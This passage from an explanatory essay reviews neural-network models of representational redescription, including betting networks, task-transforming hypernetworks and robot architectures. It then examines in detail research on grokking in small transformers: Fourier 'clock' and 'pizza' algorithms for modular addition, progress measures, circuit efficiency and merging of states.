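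Brook also tried skeletonisation, the pruning method Clark and Karmiloff-Smith had recommended, on the simpler version of the article game. Starting with three or six hidden units, Brook repeatedly removed the least relevant one and retrained the network. Errors rose and never came back down, so there was no U-shaped curve. Removing units at random did more damage, which suggests that the relevance measure was working. But the procedure pruned the only copy of the network, so it did not retain the original. Brook later added copying and weight freezing.

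### Betting on another network's answers

Axel Cleeremans and his colleagues started from Clark and Karmiloff-Smith's distinction between knowledge in a system and knowledge to the system. In *Know thyself*, Pasquali, Timmermans and Cleeremans (2010) built pairs of networks in which the second bets on whether the first is right. They were modelling experiments by Persaud and colleagues, who had asked people to place a high or low bet on each of their own answers. Someone who often answers correctly but bets badly seems unaware of that knowledge.

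In two of the three simulations, the first network is trained to reproduce its input as its output. Fixed connections subtract one from the other, unit by unit, and the second network learns to turn the differences into a high or low bet. For a task with letter strings, the researchers began by training the second network on random patterns. They then reset the first network and trained it on the strings but left the second unchanged, so the second could bet on answers to a task it had not been trained on.

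Another simulation modelled a patient with blindsight, who can locate things in part of his visual field without being aware of seeing them. With faint stimuli, the first network was right 78.5% of the time, but the second network bet well (high on a right answer or low on a wrong one) only 48.5% of the time. With clear stimuli, the figures were 80% and 66%. Pasquali and colleagues took this as a good match to the patient, who also bet badly on faint stimuli.

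The share of good bets, however, depends heavily on how readily the second network bets high, as well as on what it can detect. With faint stimuli, the first network was right on 94% of the answers that received high bets and 72% of those that received low ones, so the bets did carry information about accuracy. Many of them were bad only because the second network bet low so often. In the letter task, longer training raised the first network's accuracy from 72% to 98%, but good bets rose only from 56% to 65%, even though betting high every time would have made 98% of them good.

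Pasquali and colleagues say that the second network's representations "redescribe relevant first-order representations to the network itself", though they don't claim that the networks are conscious. The first network survives, and a new process can use information about its performance. But the pattern of differences encodes how far the first network's output was from its input, and doesn't put its knowledge of letter strings into a new format. In the third simulation, which involved choosing cards from four decks, the second network did read the first one's hidden units. Even there, the researchers thought that this knowledge stayed "in" the system, because the two networks learned together and the second had no separate representation of accuracy.

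The group later applied the idea to the brain. *Higher order thoughts in action* (Timmermans, Schilbach and colleagues, 2012) describes consciousness as an unconscious process of redescription. *Learning to be conscious* (Cleeremans, Achoui and colleagues) argues that the brain continually learns to redescribe its own activity to itself. These small networks can't settle the separate question of whether a language model can report its own states.

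### Turning a winning strategy into a losing one

People who have always tried to win at poker can try to lose if asked. Lampinen and McClelland (2020), in *Transforming task representations to perform novel tasks*, built a network that does something similar. It represents each task as a pattern of activation, which it builds from examples or a description in words. A component called a hypernetwork then converts this pattern into connection weights for the network that performs the task.

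Since the task is now a pattern, another computation can change it. Let *z* be the pattern for winning at poker and *m* the pattern for "switch to losing". If *H* is the hypernetwork and *f* the network whose weights it sets, then

*z*′ = *f*(*z*; *H*(*m*)),

and *z*′ should be the pattern for losing at poker. To play a hand *x*, the system computes *f*(*x*; *H*(*z*′)), with further layers to encode the cards and decode the bet. It uses the same *f* and *H* to change a task as to perform one.

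Lampinen and McClelland trained the system on five card games in eight variations each, but held back every variation in which the goal was to lose at poker. The system learned to switch from winning to losing on the other four games, then had to apply the switch to poker without practice. They ran similar tests on polynomials, where the system had to predict the result of an operation such as multiplying by three, and on small video games in which the good and bad colours swapped.

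| New task | Score after transforming the old task | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Polynomial, practised type of change | 89.0% | 4.3% using the old task unchanged |
| Polynomial, unpractised change | 85.5% | 19.3% using the old task unchanged |
| Losing at poker | 85% | 64% for people |
| Picking up objects, colours switched | 88.0% | −92.8% from a verbal description alone |
| Pushing objects off the board, colours switched | 71.7% | −79.7% from a verbal description alone |

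For the games, 100% means doing as well as the best possible strategy. The negative scores come from networks that received a description of the new task but couldn't transform the old one, and these networks mostly chose the wrong colour. The 19 human participants also scored 64% when they were trying to win, so they adapted without any loss, though they were worse at the game than the networks. This makes the comparison with people less impressive than it looks. In a fourth test, on classifying pictures, a description alone worked about as well as a transformation.

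This is the best result on access among these models, because one part of the system operates on the patterns another part uses. The system also makes its pattern for losing from its pattern for winning, and the original survives. But losing is a different task, so the new pattern isn't the same knowledge in a new format. There was also no earlier implicit stage, because the system learned to play games and to transform them in the same training run and used explicit patterns throughout. The hypernetwork produces a procedure from a description, whereas the children Karmiloff-Smith studied started with a procedure and later formed a description of it. The result is closer to the case of Abrahamsen's Paloma, who learned to do more with representations she already had.

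### Who did the redescribing?

A robot that learns by trial and error normally depends on its designer to choose which features of the world it tracks and which actions it can take. In *DREAM Architecture*, Doncieux, Bredeche and colleagues (2020) add a slow "redescription" loop that looks for better choices, alongside one loop that learns behaviour and another that carries it out. The robot starts with representations from its designers and is meant eventually to build its own from raw sensor and motor signals. Some of the redescription loop's goals fit Karmiloff-Smith's theory, such as getting faster at a task the robot can already do, but the loop is also meant to help with tasks the robot has never managed, which doesn't fit. The designers also divided the process into modules and chose each module's inputs and outputs.

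McClelland made a similar point about his own work with Lampinen. He wrote in 2021 that in their system the "active and constructive process is being carried out by Andrew", meaning Lampinen, and not by the network. Lampinen decided to represent tasks as patterns and to have the network practise changing them. The objection applies equally to the rule that adds units in cascade-correlation and to the wiring between Pasquali and colleagues' two networks. It would be much weaker if a new code appeared late in the training of an ordinary network that nobody had designed to redescribe.

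## What changes inside a network during grokking, when it generalises long after memorising?

Grokking is the clearest case of an ordinary network changing after it fits its training data. The network memorises its training examples, fails on new ones for a long time, and then learns to get those right too. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) discovered and named the effect in *Grokking*.

Researchers trained small transformers on tables of operations such as addition and division. The arithmetic was modular, so numbers wrapped around like the hours on a clock. Modulo 97, for example, 90 + 10 = 3, because 100 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 97. The network trained on part of each table and had to fill in the rest. Each number was an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 4 comes after 3.

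In the best-known run from "Grokking: Generalization Beyond Overfitting on Small Algorithmic Datasets", a network was trained on half of the table for division modulo 97. It got nearly all the training examples right within 1,000 steps, but showed very little sign of generalising until about step 100,000 and needed close to a million steps to do as well on the other half.

The delay depended on the amount of training data. On another task, combining two rearrangements of five objects, Power and colleagues found that when the network had 25–30% of the table, removing another 1% raised the median time to generalise by 40–50%. With much more data, networks learned the training and test examples at similar rates, so there was no grokking. Weight decay more than halved the data a network needed, compared with most of the other training methods they tried. Some operations were too hard, and networks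 never generalised on *x*³ + *xy*² + *y* even when trained on 95% of the table.

Grokking also occurs outside arithmetic. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced it on images, language and molecules, and also eliminated it on arithmetic tasks. Arithmetic remains the standard case because it is simple enough for researchers to work out what the trained network is doing.

### Adding numbers by turning around a circle

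In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113. They used weight decay and trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, with all of the training pairs in every step. The network generalised after around 10,000 steps, and they then examined its internal workings.

They found that the network treats numbers as angles, with 0 to *p* − 1 spaced evenly around a circle. Adding two numbers means adding their angles, and a full turn makes no difference, just as adding *p* makes no difference in addition modulo *p*. The numbers can also go around the circle several times before they return to the start. If they go around *k* times, each step from one number to the next is an angle of *w* = 2π*k*/*p*, and *k* is the frequency.

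For each frequency it uses, the network does the following:

1. Its first weights turn *a* and *b* into cos(*wa*), sin(*wa*), cos(*wb*) and sin(*wb*).
2. Its attention heads and the layer of units after them combine these to get the cosine and sine of the sum:

   cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*)

   sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*)cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*)sin(*wb*)

3. Its output weights give every possible answer *c* a score:

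   cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) = cos(*w*(*a* + *b*))cos(*wc*) + sin(*w*(*a* + *b*))sin(*wc*)

The last step needs only a weighted sum, because cos(*wc*) and sin(*wc*) are fixed for each answer and the network can store them as weights. The network then adds the scores from all its frequencies and picks the answer with the highest total. A cosine is largest when its angle is zero or a whole number of turns, so the right answer, *c* = *a* + *b* mod *p*, always gets the highest total.

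If *p* = 7, *a* = 3 and *b* = 5, the right answer is 1, because 8 divided by 7 leaves a remainder of 1. With *k* = 1, the angle *w* is 2π/7, or about 51.4 degrees. The cosine and sine are about −0.90 and 0.43 for 3*w*, and −0.22 and −0.97 for 5*w*. The cosine of the sum is therefore (−0.90)(−0.22) − (0.43)(−0.97), or about 0.62, and the sine is about 0.78. These are the coordinates of the number 1 on the circle. The second column of the table gives the scores with this one frequency, and the other columns show how the scores change when the network adds more.

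| Answer *c* | Score with *k* = 1 | Total with *k* = 1 and 2 | Total with *k* = 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | 0.40 | −0.50 |
| **1** | **1.00** | **2.00** | **3.00** |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.40 | −0.50 |
| 3 | −0.22 | −1.12 | −0.50 |
| 4 | −0.90 | −0.28 | −0.50 |
| 5 | −0.90 | −0.28 | −0.50 |
| 6 | −0.22 | −1.12 | −0.50 |

One frequency is enough to give the right answer the highest score, but its lead over the next-best answer is only 0.38. The lead grows to 1.60 with two frequencies and 3.50 with three, because a wrong answer that scores well on one frequency tends to score badly on another.

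With 113 numbers and a single frequency, the right answer scores barely higher than the best-scoring wrong one. At frequency 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, against 1 for the right answer. At frequency 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.990. An answer that is wrong by 16 scores close to 1 at both frequencies, but −0.56 at frequency 52. Nanda and colleagues' network used frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Four more networks, trained from different random starting weights, each used three or four frequencies, mostly different ones.

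The important evidence comes from removing parts of the network's computation, because it is easy to find waves in a network and make up a story about them. Nanda and colleagues found that removing any one of the five frequencies from the output scores raised the loss a great deal, while removing everything else lowered it by 70%. They also identified ten directions in the activations that the output weights use, a sine and a cosine for each frequency. Without these, the network did worse than random guessing. The finished network clearly depends on these frequencies, but the evidence for how it carries out the second step is weaker, and later researchers have disputed that part.

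### Two progress measures and three phases

Once Nanda and colleagues knew what algorithm the finished network used, they could look for it at earlier checkpoints. They wanted *progress measures*, quantities that change more smoothly than the ability itself and start to change before it appears. They defined two, and both start by writing the network's output scores as a sum of waves.

*Restricted loss* is the loss computed using only the waves for the five key frequencies. If it is low, the general algorithm already works at that checkpoint, even if something else in the network outweighs it.

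*Excluded loss* is the loss on the training examples when only the five key frequencies are removed. Memorised answers should be spread over many frequencies, so losing these five should do them little harm. If the loss is high, the network has come to rely on the general algorithm even for examples it had memorised.

| Phase | Training steps | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Ordinary loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
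| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | Falls | Stays high | Falls on training data, stays high on test data |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Rises | Starts to fall | Flat on both |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Levels off | Keeps falling | Drops suddenly on test data |

During the 8,000 steps of circuit formation, the network keeps getting the training examples right and the test examples wrong, but internally it is changing how it gets the training examples right. During the cleanup that follows, weight decay removes what is left of the memorised solution. This looks unlike Karmiloff-Smith's theory, in which the old procedure survives.

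All five networks finished memorising by about step 1,400, but the later phases came at different times. In Nanda and colleagues' experiments, networks without weight decay or some other form of regularisation (a pressure towards simpler solutions) didn't grok. In a typical run without weight decay, the excluded loss never rose, which suggests that the general circuit didn't form. But weight decay isn't necessary for grokking in general, since Power and colleagues' most famous run had none. They left it out to show how late generalisation could begin, and they trained for a million steps, whereas Nanda and colleagues stopped at 40,000. Nanda and colleagues speculate that instabilities in runs without weight decay act as a hidden form of regularisation.

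Both measures also depend on key frequencies taken from the finished network, so they can't be calculated during training and could miss a code that the network used for a while and then dropped. Nanda and colleagues partly address this by calculating excluded loss for each of the 56 possible frequencies and taking the highest value, which gave broadly similar results.

### Why the jump is sudden

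A network's accuracy depends only on which answer gets the highest score. For a pair it hasn't seen, the general circuit favours the right answer, while what remains of the memorised solution adds little more than noise. Suppose the circuit puts the right answer 4 points ahead of a wrong one, but the memorised part puts the wrong one 5 points ahead, so the network gets the pair wrong. If the memorised part fades until it contributes only 3 points, the network gets the pair right, even though the circuit hasn't improved. The same circuit handles every pair, so many pairs will switch from wrong to right at around the same time.

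These numbers are made up, but they fit what Nanda and colleagues saw. When the researchers kept only the key frequencies, accuracy on unseen pairs rose well before the full network's accuracy did, so the network could already generalise while noise was hiding that ability.

The internal change is continuous, but it speeds up during the cleanup phase, so describing it as gradual inside and sudden outside is too neat. In that phase the weights shrink faster than before and quickly become more concentrated on the key frequencies. The restricted loss curve also bends when the test loss starts to drop. Nanda and colleagues had no theory that could predict when the change would speed up.

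In Power and colleagues' run without weight decay, the loss on unseen examples rose from about step 100 to step 100,000 and then fell. Only the recovery resembles children's U-shaped curves, because the network had never done well on unseen examples.

### Is the algorithm really a clock?

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, named Nanda and colleagues' algorithm the Clock and argued that similar networks often learn another one, which they called the Pizza. Both start by placing *a* and *b* on a circle. The Clock adds their angles, for which it has to multiply sines and cosines. The Pizza takes the average of the two points, which lies somewhere inside the circle, and works out which slice it is in. This doesn't require multiplying one input by the other, which makes it easier for a network whose attention is fixed. Its scores are

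|cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)).

The second part is the Clock's score. The first part shrinks all the scores when *a* and *b* are far apart on the circle. In the example with *p* = 7, it is 0.62 for 3 + 5, so the right answer scores 0.62 instead of 1. It is only 0.22 for 0 + 3, because 0 and 3 are almost opposite each other. On a twelve-hour clock face, 1 and 7 are exactly opposite, so their average is the centre of the circle. The average of 2 and 8 is also the centre, so the Pizza gives both pairs the same scores even though their sums are different.

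Extra frequencies help with this too, because two numbers that are opposite on one circle will usually be closer together on another. When Zhong and colleagues left a Pizza network only one of its circles, the network got 32.8% of sums right, compared with 91.4% with three circles. The Pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variation in the single-circle scores, while the Clock formula accounted for about 75%.

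Later work has mostly revised the view that a small change in a network's design could lead it to a completely different algorithm. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, compared hundreds of networks and examined a Clock network and a Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published. In the first layer after attention, where the two should have differed, both showed the disc expected of the Pizza. They concluded that the Clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice". However, Zhong and colleagues' networks did differ in their output scores, so the claim is best read as applying to the representations networks build on the way to an answer.

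McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, proposed a description that covers both, based on the Chinese remainder theorem, which shows how to recover a number from its remainders. For example, several numbers below 91 leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, and several leave a remainder of 10 when divided by 13, but only 10 does both. In the network, each frequency similarly narrows the answer down to a group of candidates, though only roughly, and the right answer is the one common to all the groups.

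This also explains why networks need so few frequencies. McCracken and colleagues proved that the number needed for the correct answer to score well above the others grows only with the logarithm of *p*, and found this pattern in trained networks across a wide range of *p*. The exception is a network with one hidden layer and no trainable first step for turning numbers into activations, which learns every available frequency.

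Most of Nanda and colleagues' account still holds. The networks do put numbers on circles, use a handful of frequencies and give the right answer the highest score because the waves line up at that answer. Researchers have since corrected the second step, in which the network combines *a* and *b*. That correction took more than two years, even though the networks were trained on a task anyone can understand, which is a reason for caution about circuits in much larger models.

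### Can anyone see it coming?

Since the original progress measures need the finished network, researchers have looked for signals they can measure during training. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, measured how widely a network spreads its activations over the directions available to it. They take the last hidden layer, which has *d* units, and find the share of the variation, *q*ᵢ, that lies along each of its *d* main directions. The normalised spectral entropy is

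*H* = −Σᵢ *q*ᵢ log *q*ᵢ / log *d*.

The entropy of a network's activations is 1 if they vary equally in all directions and 0 if they vary in only one. In ten networks learning addition modulo 97, this entropy fell slowly after memorisation. A sharper drop came on average 1,020 steps before the network generalised, at around step 14,360.

The drop in entropy is a better-supported warning sign of generalisation than the critical value of about 0.61, which Truong and colleagues say the entropy crosses before every network generalises. That value is the average entropy at the moment of generalisation. Individual networks ranged from 0.584 to 0.654, and a network that generalised at 0.654 hadn't yet fallen to 0.61.

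They also tried to prevent the drop by mixing a little of one example's activations into another's at every training step. This delayed generalisation by about 5,000 steps, or by about 8,300 when they also kept the overall size of the weights the same as in normal training. They acknowledge that the mixing may have disrupted training in other ways.

Low entropy doesn't guarantee that a network will generalise, either, because the few directions on which it has concentrated its activations may be the wrong ones. In a network without attention, entropy fell from 0.76 to 0.15, yet test accuracy stayed near zero for 80,000 steps. Truong and colleagues suggest that such networks are poorly suited to learning the right waves. That can't be the whole explanation, because other researchers have trained networks without attention that do learn them.

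Another signal is how much a network's weights depend on the order in which it learns from two batches of training examples. Xu (2026) measured this in *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* and found that the effect of the order began to grow 600–1,600 steps before generalisation. But it also grew 30- to 50-fold on two operations that the network never learned to generalise. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) applies the same measure to two tasks outside arithmetic: turning simple commands into actions and matching nested brackets.

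Weight size is a less dependable guide. It fell throughout circuit formation in Nanda and colleagues' network, but rose and then levelled off in Truong and colleagues'. According to *ILDR* (2026), which proposes a measure of how cleanly a network separates its classes, the weights usually shrink only when the network generalises or afterwards.

False alarms are the main weakness in much of this work, because a signal that always appears before grokking may also appear in networks that never grok. *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (2026) handles this better by testing its detector on 17 new runs, 12 of which didn't grok, and reporting both false alarms and how early the detector gave warning. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) reports that its own spectral indicator looked promising at first but failed a confirmation test.

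### When does the new code begin?

The phases that Nanda and colleagues describe fit the timing criterion well, since the general circuit forms after step 1,400, when the network has already memorised its examples. More recent work suggests that the circuit starts forming earlier.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, studied a simpler network without attention, mostly with *p* = 23. By the end of training, each unit responds to a single frequency, but its score includes errors that depend on where its wave starts. These starting points are evenly spread, so most of the errors cancel when the network adds the scores, and the right answer wins by something like a majority vote. Even when these errors cancel perfectly, two wrong answers, 2*a* and 2*b*, still get half the boost that the right one gets. For 3 + 5 modulo 7, these wrong answers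 would be 6 and 3.

Random initial weights contain a little of every frequency, and these frequencies compete within each unit from the start of training. He et al. proved, for a simplified version of the network, that the frequency that wins is the one that starts out strongest and with its input and output waves best aligned. They compare this to a lottery in which the initial weights are the tickets.

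He and colleagues also revised the three phases described by Nanda and colleagues, proposing memorisation followed by two stages of generalisation. During memorisation, all the frequencies in a unit grow, but at different rates, producing what they call a "perturbed Fourier solution" that fits only the training data. In the next stage, the leading frequency keeps growing while weight decay prunes the others, and the test loss drops sharply. From about step 10,000, weight decay drives most of the change and slowly brings test accuracy up to 100%. Pruning and circuit formation therefore overlap, whereas Nanda and colleagues had put most of the pruning in a separate final phase. The two teams used different networks, and He and colleagues trained on 75% of the pairs instead of 30%, so each description may be right for its own case.

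Truong and colleagues' data give only weak support for an early start. They measured how closely the main directions in the last hidden layer matched waves in the sum *a* + *b*, on a scale from 0 to 1. The match rose from 0.115 to about 0.25 in the first 200 steps, while the network was memorising, and then to about 0.62 by the time it generalised. Only the later rise is good evidence of a new code, because they measured the match on training examples and kept the best out of 96 waves. A network that had simply grouped those examples by their memorised answers, in no particular order, could score nearly 0.3 by chance.

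The layers also change at different times. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) notes that in studies of modular addition, the last layer usually forms a circle before the first layer has settled. There may therefore be no single checkpoint at which the network's representation changes.

On balance, grokking still comes close to meeting the criterion. The initial weights favour some frequencies, but, as with NETtalk before training, this preference doesn't yet represent anything. The frequencies begin to separate during memorisation, but the network turns them into a usable code mostly after its training error is already close to zero. This doesn't settle whether it builds the code from what it memorised or alongside it.

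## Is the general solution made from the memorised one?

A network that groks might build its general solution out of the memorised one, or it might build the two separately and gradually lose the memorised one. Test accuracy would jump late in either case, but only the first could be redescription, because redescription requires the new representation to be made from the old one.

### Two circuits competing for weight

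Varma, Shah and colleagues argue in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) that the two solutions are separate circuits. They start from the fact that a network can keep lowering its loss after it gets every training example right. In addition modulo 113, if the right answer scores 10 points higher than each of the 112 wrong ones, the loss is ln(1 + 112*e*⁻¹⁰), or about 0.005. If it scores 20 points higher, the loss is about 0.0000002. Gradient descent therefore keeps widening the gap, which requires larger weights, while weight decay keeps shrinking them.

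A circuit is *efficient* if it can give the correct answer a large lead using small weights. When two circuits both get the training examples right, the network can lower its total loss by strengthening the more efficient one and weakening the other. According to Varma and colleagues, grokking happens if the general circuit is more efficient than the memorising one but slower to learn.

The researchers tested this in a simulation with two fixed lookup tables, one that was right on every example and one that was right only on the training examples. Gradient descent could change only how much each table contributed to the output. The simulation produced the delayed drop in test loss seen in grokking. When the researchers made the general table less efficient, test loss never dropped, and when both tables were equally quick to learn, there was no delay. Both tables were there from the start,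 so neither was made from the other. A grokking curve is therefore no evidence that the general solution came from the memorised one.

The theory also explains why grokking depends on the amount of data. A memorising circuit needs more weight for every example it stores, while a general circuit can handle new examples without more weight. Suppose memorising takes one unit of weight per example and the general rule takes 1,000 units in total. Memorising then takes less weight than the rule with 500 examples, but more with 2,000. The *critical data size* is the number of examples at which both take the same weight, which is 1,000 in this case.

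Varma and colleagues measured how large the weights had to be for each solution. They trained some networks on random answers, which a network can only memorise, and others on so much data that over 95% of the output came from the waves of the general solution. The memorising networks needed larger weights as the data grew and the general ones did not, although the size needed varied a lot from one random start to another.

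They then predicted two effects that they believed nobody had reported. The first is *ungrokking*: a network that has learned the general rule should go back to memorising if it is trained further on a dataset smaller than the critical size. They trained networks on the whole addition table and then on only part of it. Test accuracy stayed high if the part was large enough and otherwise fell to near zero, with a sharp boundary between the two. The strength of weight decay made no difference to the final accuracy. Networks often forget old skills when they learn new ones, but here the researchers had only removed examples.

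The other effect is *semi-grokking*, in which a network close to the critical size ends up using both circuits, with middling test accuracy. This is compatible with the theory but does not follow from it. At least 6 of 200 runs clearly ended this way, and one example settled at 83%. Many other runs stayed at middling accuracy for millions of epochs before generalising fully.

A network can also lose its general solution while still training on all its data. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) reports "anti-grokking", in which test accuracy fell substantially when training continued long after grokking. Circuit efficiency doesn't obviously explain this, since the general circuit should still have been the more efficient one.

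If the general circuit forms independently, a network shouldn't have to memorise first. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (Song and Ye, 2026) tested this on modular division with small transformers of many sizes. Smaller networks could generalise without delay even when they had room to memorise all the training answers, and only larger ones generalised late in all ten runs.

Song and Ye explain this by comparing how long a network takes to memorise the data with how long it takes to find the rule. They found that memorising random answers takes roughly 12.07*e*^(11.11*f*) epochs, where *f* is the share of the network's capacity that the data would fill. That is about 37 epochs if the data would fill a tenth of it and about 3,100 if they would fill half. The same data fill more of a small network's capacity, so a small network finds the rule before it has finished memorising, while a large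 one memorises first. The network size at which grokking began tracked the size at which the two times were equal, though with a consistent offset. The small networks may have memorised some examples along the way, but they evidently didn't need a complete memorised solution to build on.

### Old states that merge into new ones

The evidence is different for recurrent networks, which read an input one symbol at a time and update the same hidden activations after each symbol. *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (van Rossem and Saxe, 2025) trained such a network to report whether a string of zeros and ones contained an odd or even number of ones, using every string up to ten symbols long. This task needs only two internal states, one for odd and one for even.

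At first the network gave each string its own state, forming a branching tree that would have 2,047 states if complete. Around the time the training loss reached zero, states started to merge. Eventually every new symbol led back to an existing state, so the network had learned a *finite automaton*, a machine with a fixed set of states and rules for moving between them. It could then handle strings of any length, and the researchers tested it on up to 10,000 symbols.

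The strings 11 and 0110 illustrate why states merge. Both contain an even number of ones, so the right answers are the same whatever symbols come next. Suppose the two strings produce similar activations, and the network gives the right answer after 11 but not after 0110. Moving the activations for 0110 towards those for 11 will improve the answer, because similar activations tend to produce similar outputs. Gradient descent can therefore pull the two together until they are identical. All 103,460 pairs of states that merged had the same future outputs. Van Rossem and Saxe's mathematical account of merging includes neither weight decay nor noise, but it requires enough data and small initial weights.

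This network did make its general solution from its memorised one, since the states of the finished automaton are old states that merged. The conversion happened during training, and the finished network doesn't repeat it each time it runs. The distinctions between the merged states are gone. The result may not apply to the standard examples of grokking. When van Rossem and Saxe trained a transformer on modular subtraction, they saw merging in its attention patterns but no clear merging in its hidden activations.

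Another network kept part of an earlier circuit and lost the rest. In *MINAR*, He, Jenne and colleagues (2026) trained a network to find shortest paths through a graph, a set of points joined by lines of different lengths. The usual method, the Bellman–Ford algorithm, repeatedly updates each point's distance from the start. It adds each neighbour's distance to the length of the line between the neighbour and the point, then keeps the smallest sum. After about 1,000 epochs, the network could find shortest paths on graphs much larger than those in its training data. By the end of training, 10 of its 18,240 connections were enough for the task, but these ten couldn't do it alone until about epoch 3,000.

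A penalty on the size of the weights had pruned a larger working circuit down to the small one. The network had needed the pruned connections to find paths, so they weren't left over from memorising. Clark and Karmiloff-Smith proposed a similar kind of pruning, but of a spare copy, which this network didn't have. The network generalised almost as soon as it fitted its training data, so this isn't grokking. Nothing suggests that the smaller circuit calculates distances in a new way.

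### Fitting, then forgetting

Some researchers think all deep networks first fit their data and then simplify what they have learned. In *A Two-Phase Perspective on Deep Learning Dynamics*, De Mello Koch and Ghosh (2025) trained transformers without weight decay on modular division and on combining rearrangements of five objects. They estimated how much information the hidden layers carried about the input. The estimate rose while the networks fitted the training data and fell as they came to generalise. On division, the training error was close to zero after about 5,000 steps, and generalisation took about 100,000. De Mello Koch and Ghosh describe the second phase as a useful kind of forgetting.

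A network with no randomness loses information about its input only when two inputs produce exactly the same activations, so a measured fall in that information can depend on how coarsely researchers group similar activations. Evidence that a network forgets its memorised solution also doesn't show where the general one came from.

Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Two Speeds of Learning*, separated changes in a network's representation from changes in how it uses that representation. They wrote each network as

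*f*(*x*) = *W*φ(*x*),

where the *encoder* φ turns an input into activations and the *readout* *W*, the last layer, turns those activations into scores. To judge the encoder, they projected its activations onto a few random directions and checked whether flat boundaries could still separate the classes. The fewer directions this takes, the better the encoder has sorted the inputs.

The encoder improved gradually throughout training on arithmetic, rearrangements and a task about odd and even counts. Depending on the task and network, 20–80% of its total improvement on training examples and 5–50% of its improvement on test examples came before test accuracy began to rise. Meanwhile, updates to the readout favoured the training examples. Test accuracy therefore lagged partly because the readout suited the memorised examples better than new ones. This doesn't show whether the general solution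 was made from the memorised one, because a single encoder can contain circuits for both.

In *Omnigrok*, Liu and colleagues produced a well-known case of grokking on images of handwritten digits by starting with unusually large weights and using only 1,000 of the 60,000 training images. Chou and colleagues applied the same method to this case and found that the encoder got worse during the long delay before the network generalised. With ordinary settings, both the decline and the delay disappeared.

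### Facts that join an existing circuit

To answer "When was Barack's wife born?", a network has to recall that his wife is Michelle and then when she was born. Michelle is the *bridge* between the two facts. *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (2024) found that transformers can learn to answer such two-step questions by grokking, but not when the facts appeared in training only on their own, never as part of a two-step question. An ordinary transformer has different weights in each layer. It looks up the first fact in the lower layers and the second in the upper ones, and nothing in training pushes it to store a fact in the upper layers unless a training question uses that fact in the second step. *How do Transformers Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (2025) found that networks later learned to use facts seen only on their own in the first step, but consistently failed to use them in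 the second.

He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, avoided this problem with a transformer that reuses the same weights in different layers. They made up 40,000 facts and trained the network on all of them as one-step questions, but left 2,000 of the facts out of the two-step training questions. The network fitted its training data in about 100,000 steps. Over the next 200,000 steps, the right bridge began to appear in its middle layers for questions about those 2,000 facts. Its answers to those questions became reliable only after about a million steps.

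The researchers then added two-step training questions that used the held-back facts in both positions. Within 300,000 steps, the network answered through the bridge, by the same route as the network that had grokked. He, Zhang and colleagues conclude that the circuit forms early, for facts that appear in two-step training questions, and that grokking gradually brings the other memorised facts into it. This fits the finding in the survey *Opening the Black Box* (2026) that grokking is faster when training includes more two-step questions per single fact.

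In these networks, the general circuit depends on the memorised facts rather than replacing them, and grokking makes the facts available to it. This is close to Clark and Karmiloff-Smith's idea of knowledge *in* a system becoming knowledge *to* the system. However, the experiment doesn't show that the format of the facts changed. An existing process may simply have gained access to them.

The access was also limited. After learning 2,000 new facts, the network could immediately use them in the first step of a question but not in the second. Another network trained on extra questions that used the held-back facts only in the second step. Its accuracy curve looked like grokking, but its answers didn't go through the bridge, and it failed to combine new facts with old ones.

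The memorised solution can even depend on the general one. *Reason to Rote* (2025) examined networks that had learned two-step questions and also memorised wrong answers to some of them. Removing the bridge (the answer to the first step) from the activations also substantially harmed the networks' recall of the wrong answers. The two solutions are hard to keep apart even deliberately. *Memorization Sinks* (2025) describes an experiment in which repeated texts could change only one set of a language model's units and other texts only another set. As training went on, removing the units for repeated texts increasingly harmed the model's predictions on new text.

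### What keeps the network changing?

Karmiloff-Smith thought that children recode what they know after they succeed, without an outside error to correct. By contrast, the remaining loss still corrects a network that has reached perfect training accuracy. In van Rossem and Saxe's theory, this correction is enough to make states merge.

Weight decay usually speeds up the change. In *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026), doubling it shortened the time to generalise by about 36%. By the time the typical network generalised, its weights had shrunk to 42% of their size at memorisation. The study says networks with too little weight decay never generalise, but its runs stopped after 150,000 steps, and other networks have grokked without weight decay. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026) reports that Kumar and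 colleagues achieved this with plain gradient descent. Varma and colleagues call grokking without weight decay the biggest limitation of their explanation, and suspect that some other effect of training also favours efficient circuits.

Noise is another possible cause. Most training uses a small, random batch of examples at each step, so the updates vary from batch to batch. Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, deliberately started linear networks in a state that captured only one of two patterns in the data. A network took about 5,500 epochs to learn the second pattern, compared with about 10 from a random start. The waiting time τ followed

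ln τ = ln τ₀ + *cB*/η,

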